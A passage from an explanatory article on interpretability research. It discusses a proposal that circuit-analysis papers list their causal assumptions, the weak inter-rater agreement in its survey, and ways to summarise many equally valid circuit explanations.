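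Two people then independently classified 30 papers. None appeared to have a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 used a score in place of the missing assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the classifiers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they were very unlikely to find a section in the main text. The count of zero out of 30 therefore adds little to the finding from the first ten papers.

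The other counts are also uncertain. The two classifiers agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their κ was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their κ on whether a score had replaced the assumptions was 0.43. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and say their results don't estimate how common the problem is across the field.

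Researchers may test an assumption without listing it in a separate section. Lin and Liu classify Wang and colleagues' study of name completion as one that used scores in place of assumptions. But Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that their circuit contained every pathway, though not under that name. They designed their completeness test around a network with two identical circuits, and reported the cases in which their own circuit failed it. A list of assumptions would still have helped readers see that the test had cast doubt on this one.

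Lin and Liu expect some researchers to reply that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. They answer that the requirements apply only to papers that make causal claims, and that other researchers can describe their results in different terms. They also acknowledge that a compulsory section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. This risk seems serious, because researchers can easily copy the statement "we assume there are no parallel pathways" into every paper, and it is informative only if someone has looked for such pathways.

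### Can anyone read the whole set?

A more practical objection is that a complete set of explanations may be too long to be useful to a reader, even if every one is correct. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation in one small XOR network.

Researchers in other areas of machine learning already summarise large sets of this kind. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform a task almost equally well. *VAR* (2025) describes tools for exploring one, including interactive displays of decision trees and plots in which each dot is a model and its position shows how much the model relies on each variable. A researcher could plot circuits in the same way to see quickly how they differ in the components they use.

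Some summaries would be misleading, though. In the four-component network, each component appears in one of the three smallest sufficient circuits. A chart of how often components appear would therefore make all four look equally important, although A and B each work alone and C and D work only together. The rule "A, or B, or both C and D" is just as short and fully describes all three circuits.

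A short rule can also describe a very large set of circuits. Suppose a computation has ten steps and either of two interchangeable components can perform each step. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, and "ten steps, with two interchangeable components for each" describes them all exactly. This description is easier to understand than any one of the circuits presented as the only one.

This reply works only if the candidates have such a pattern and researchers can find it. A search of a language model returns a few circuits out of an unknown number, and the pattern among those few may not hold for the rest. Researchers can test the pattern by using it to predict circuits that the search didn't return, then checking whether they work. In the ten-step example, choosing one component at random for each step should always produce a working circuit. If many of these circuits failed,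 the components would not be freely interchangeable and the short description would be wrong.
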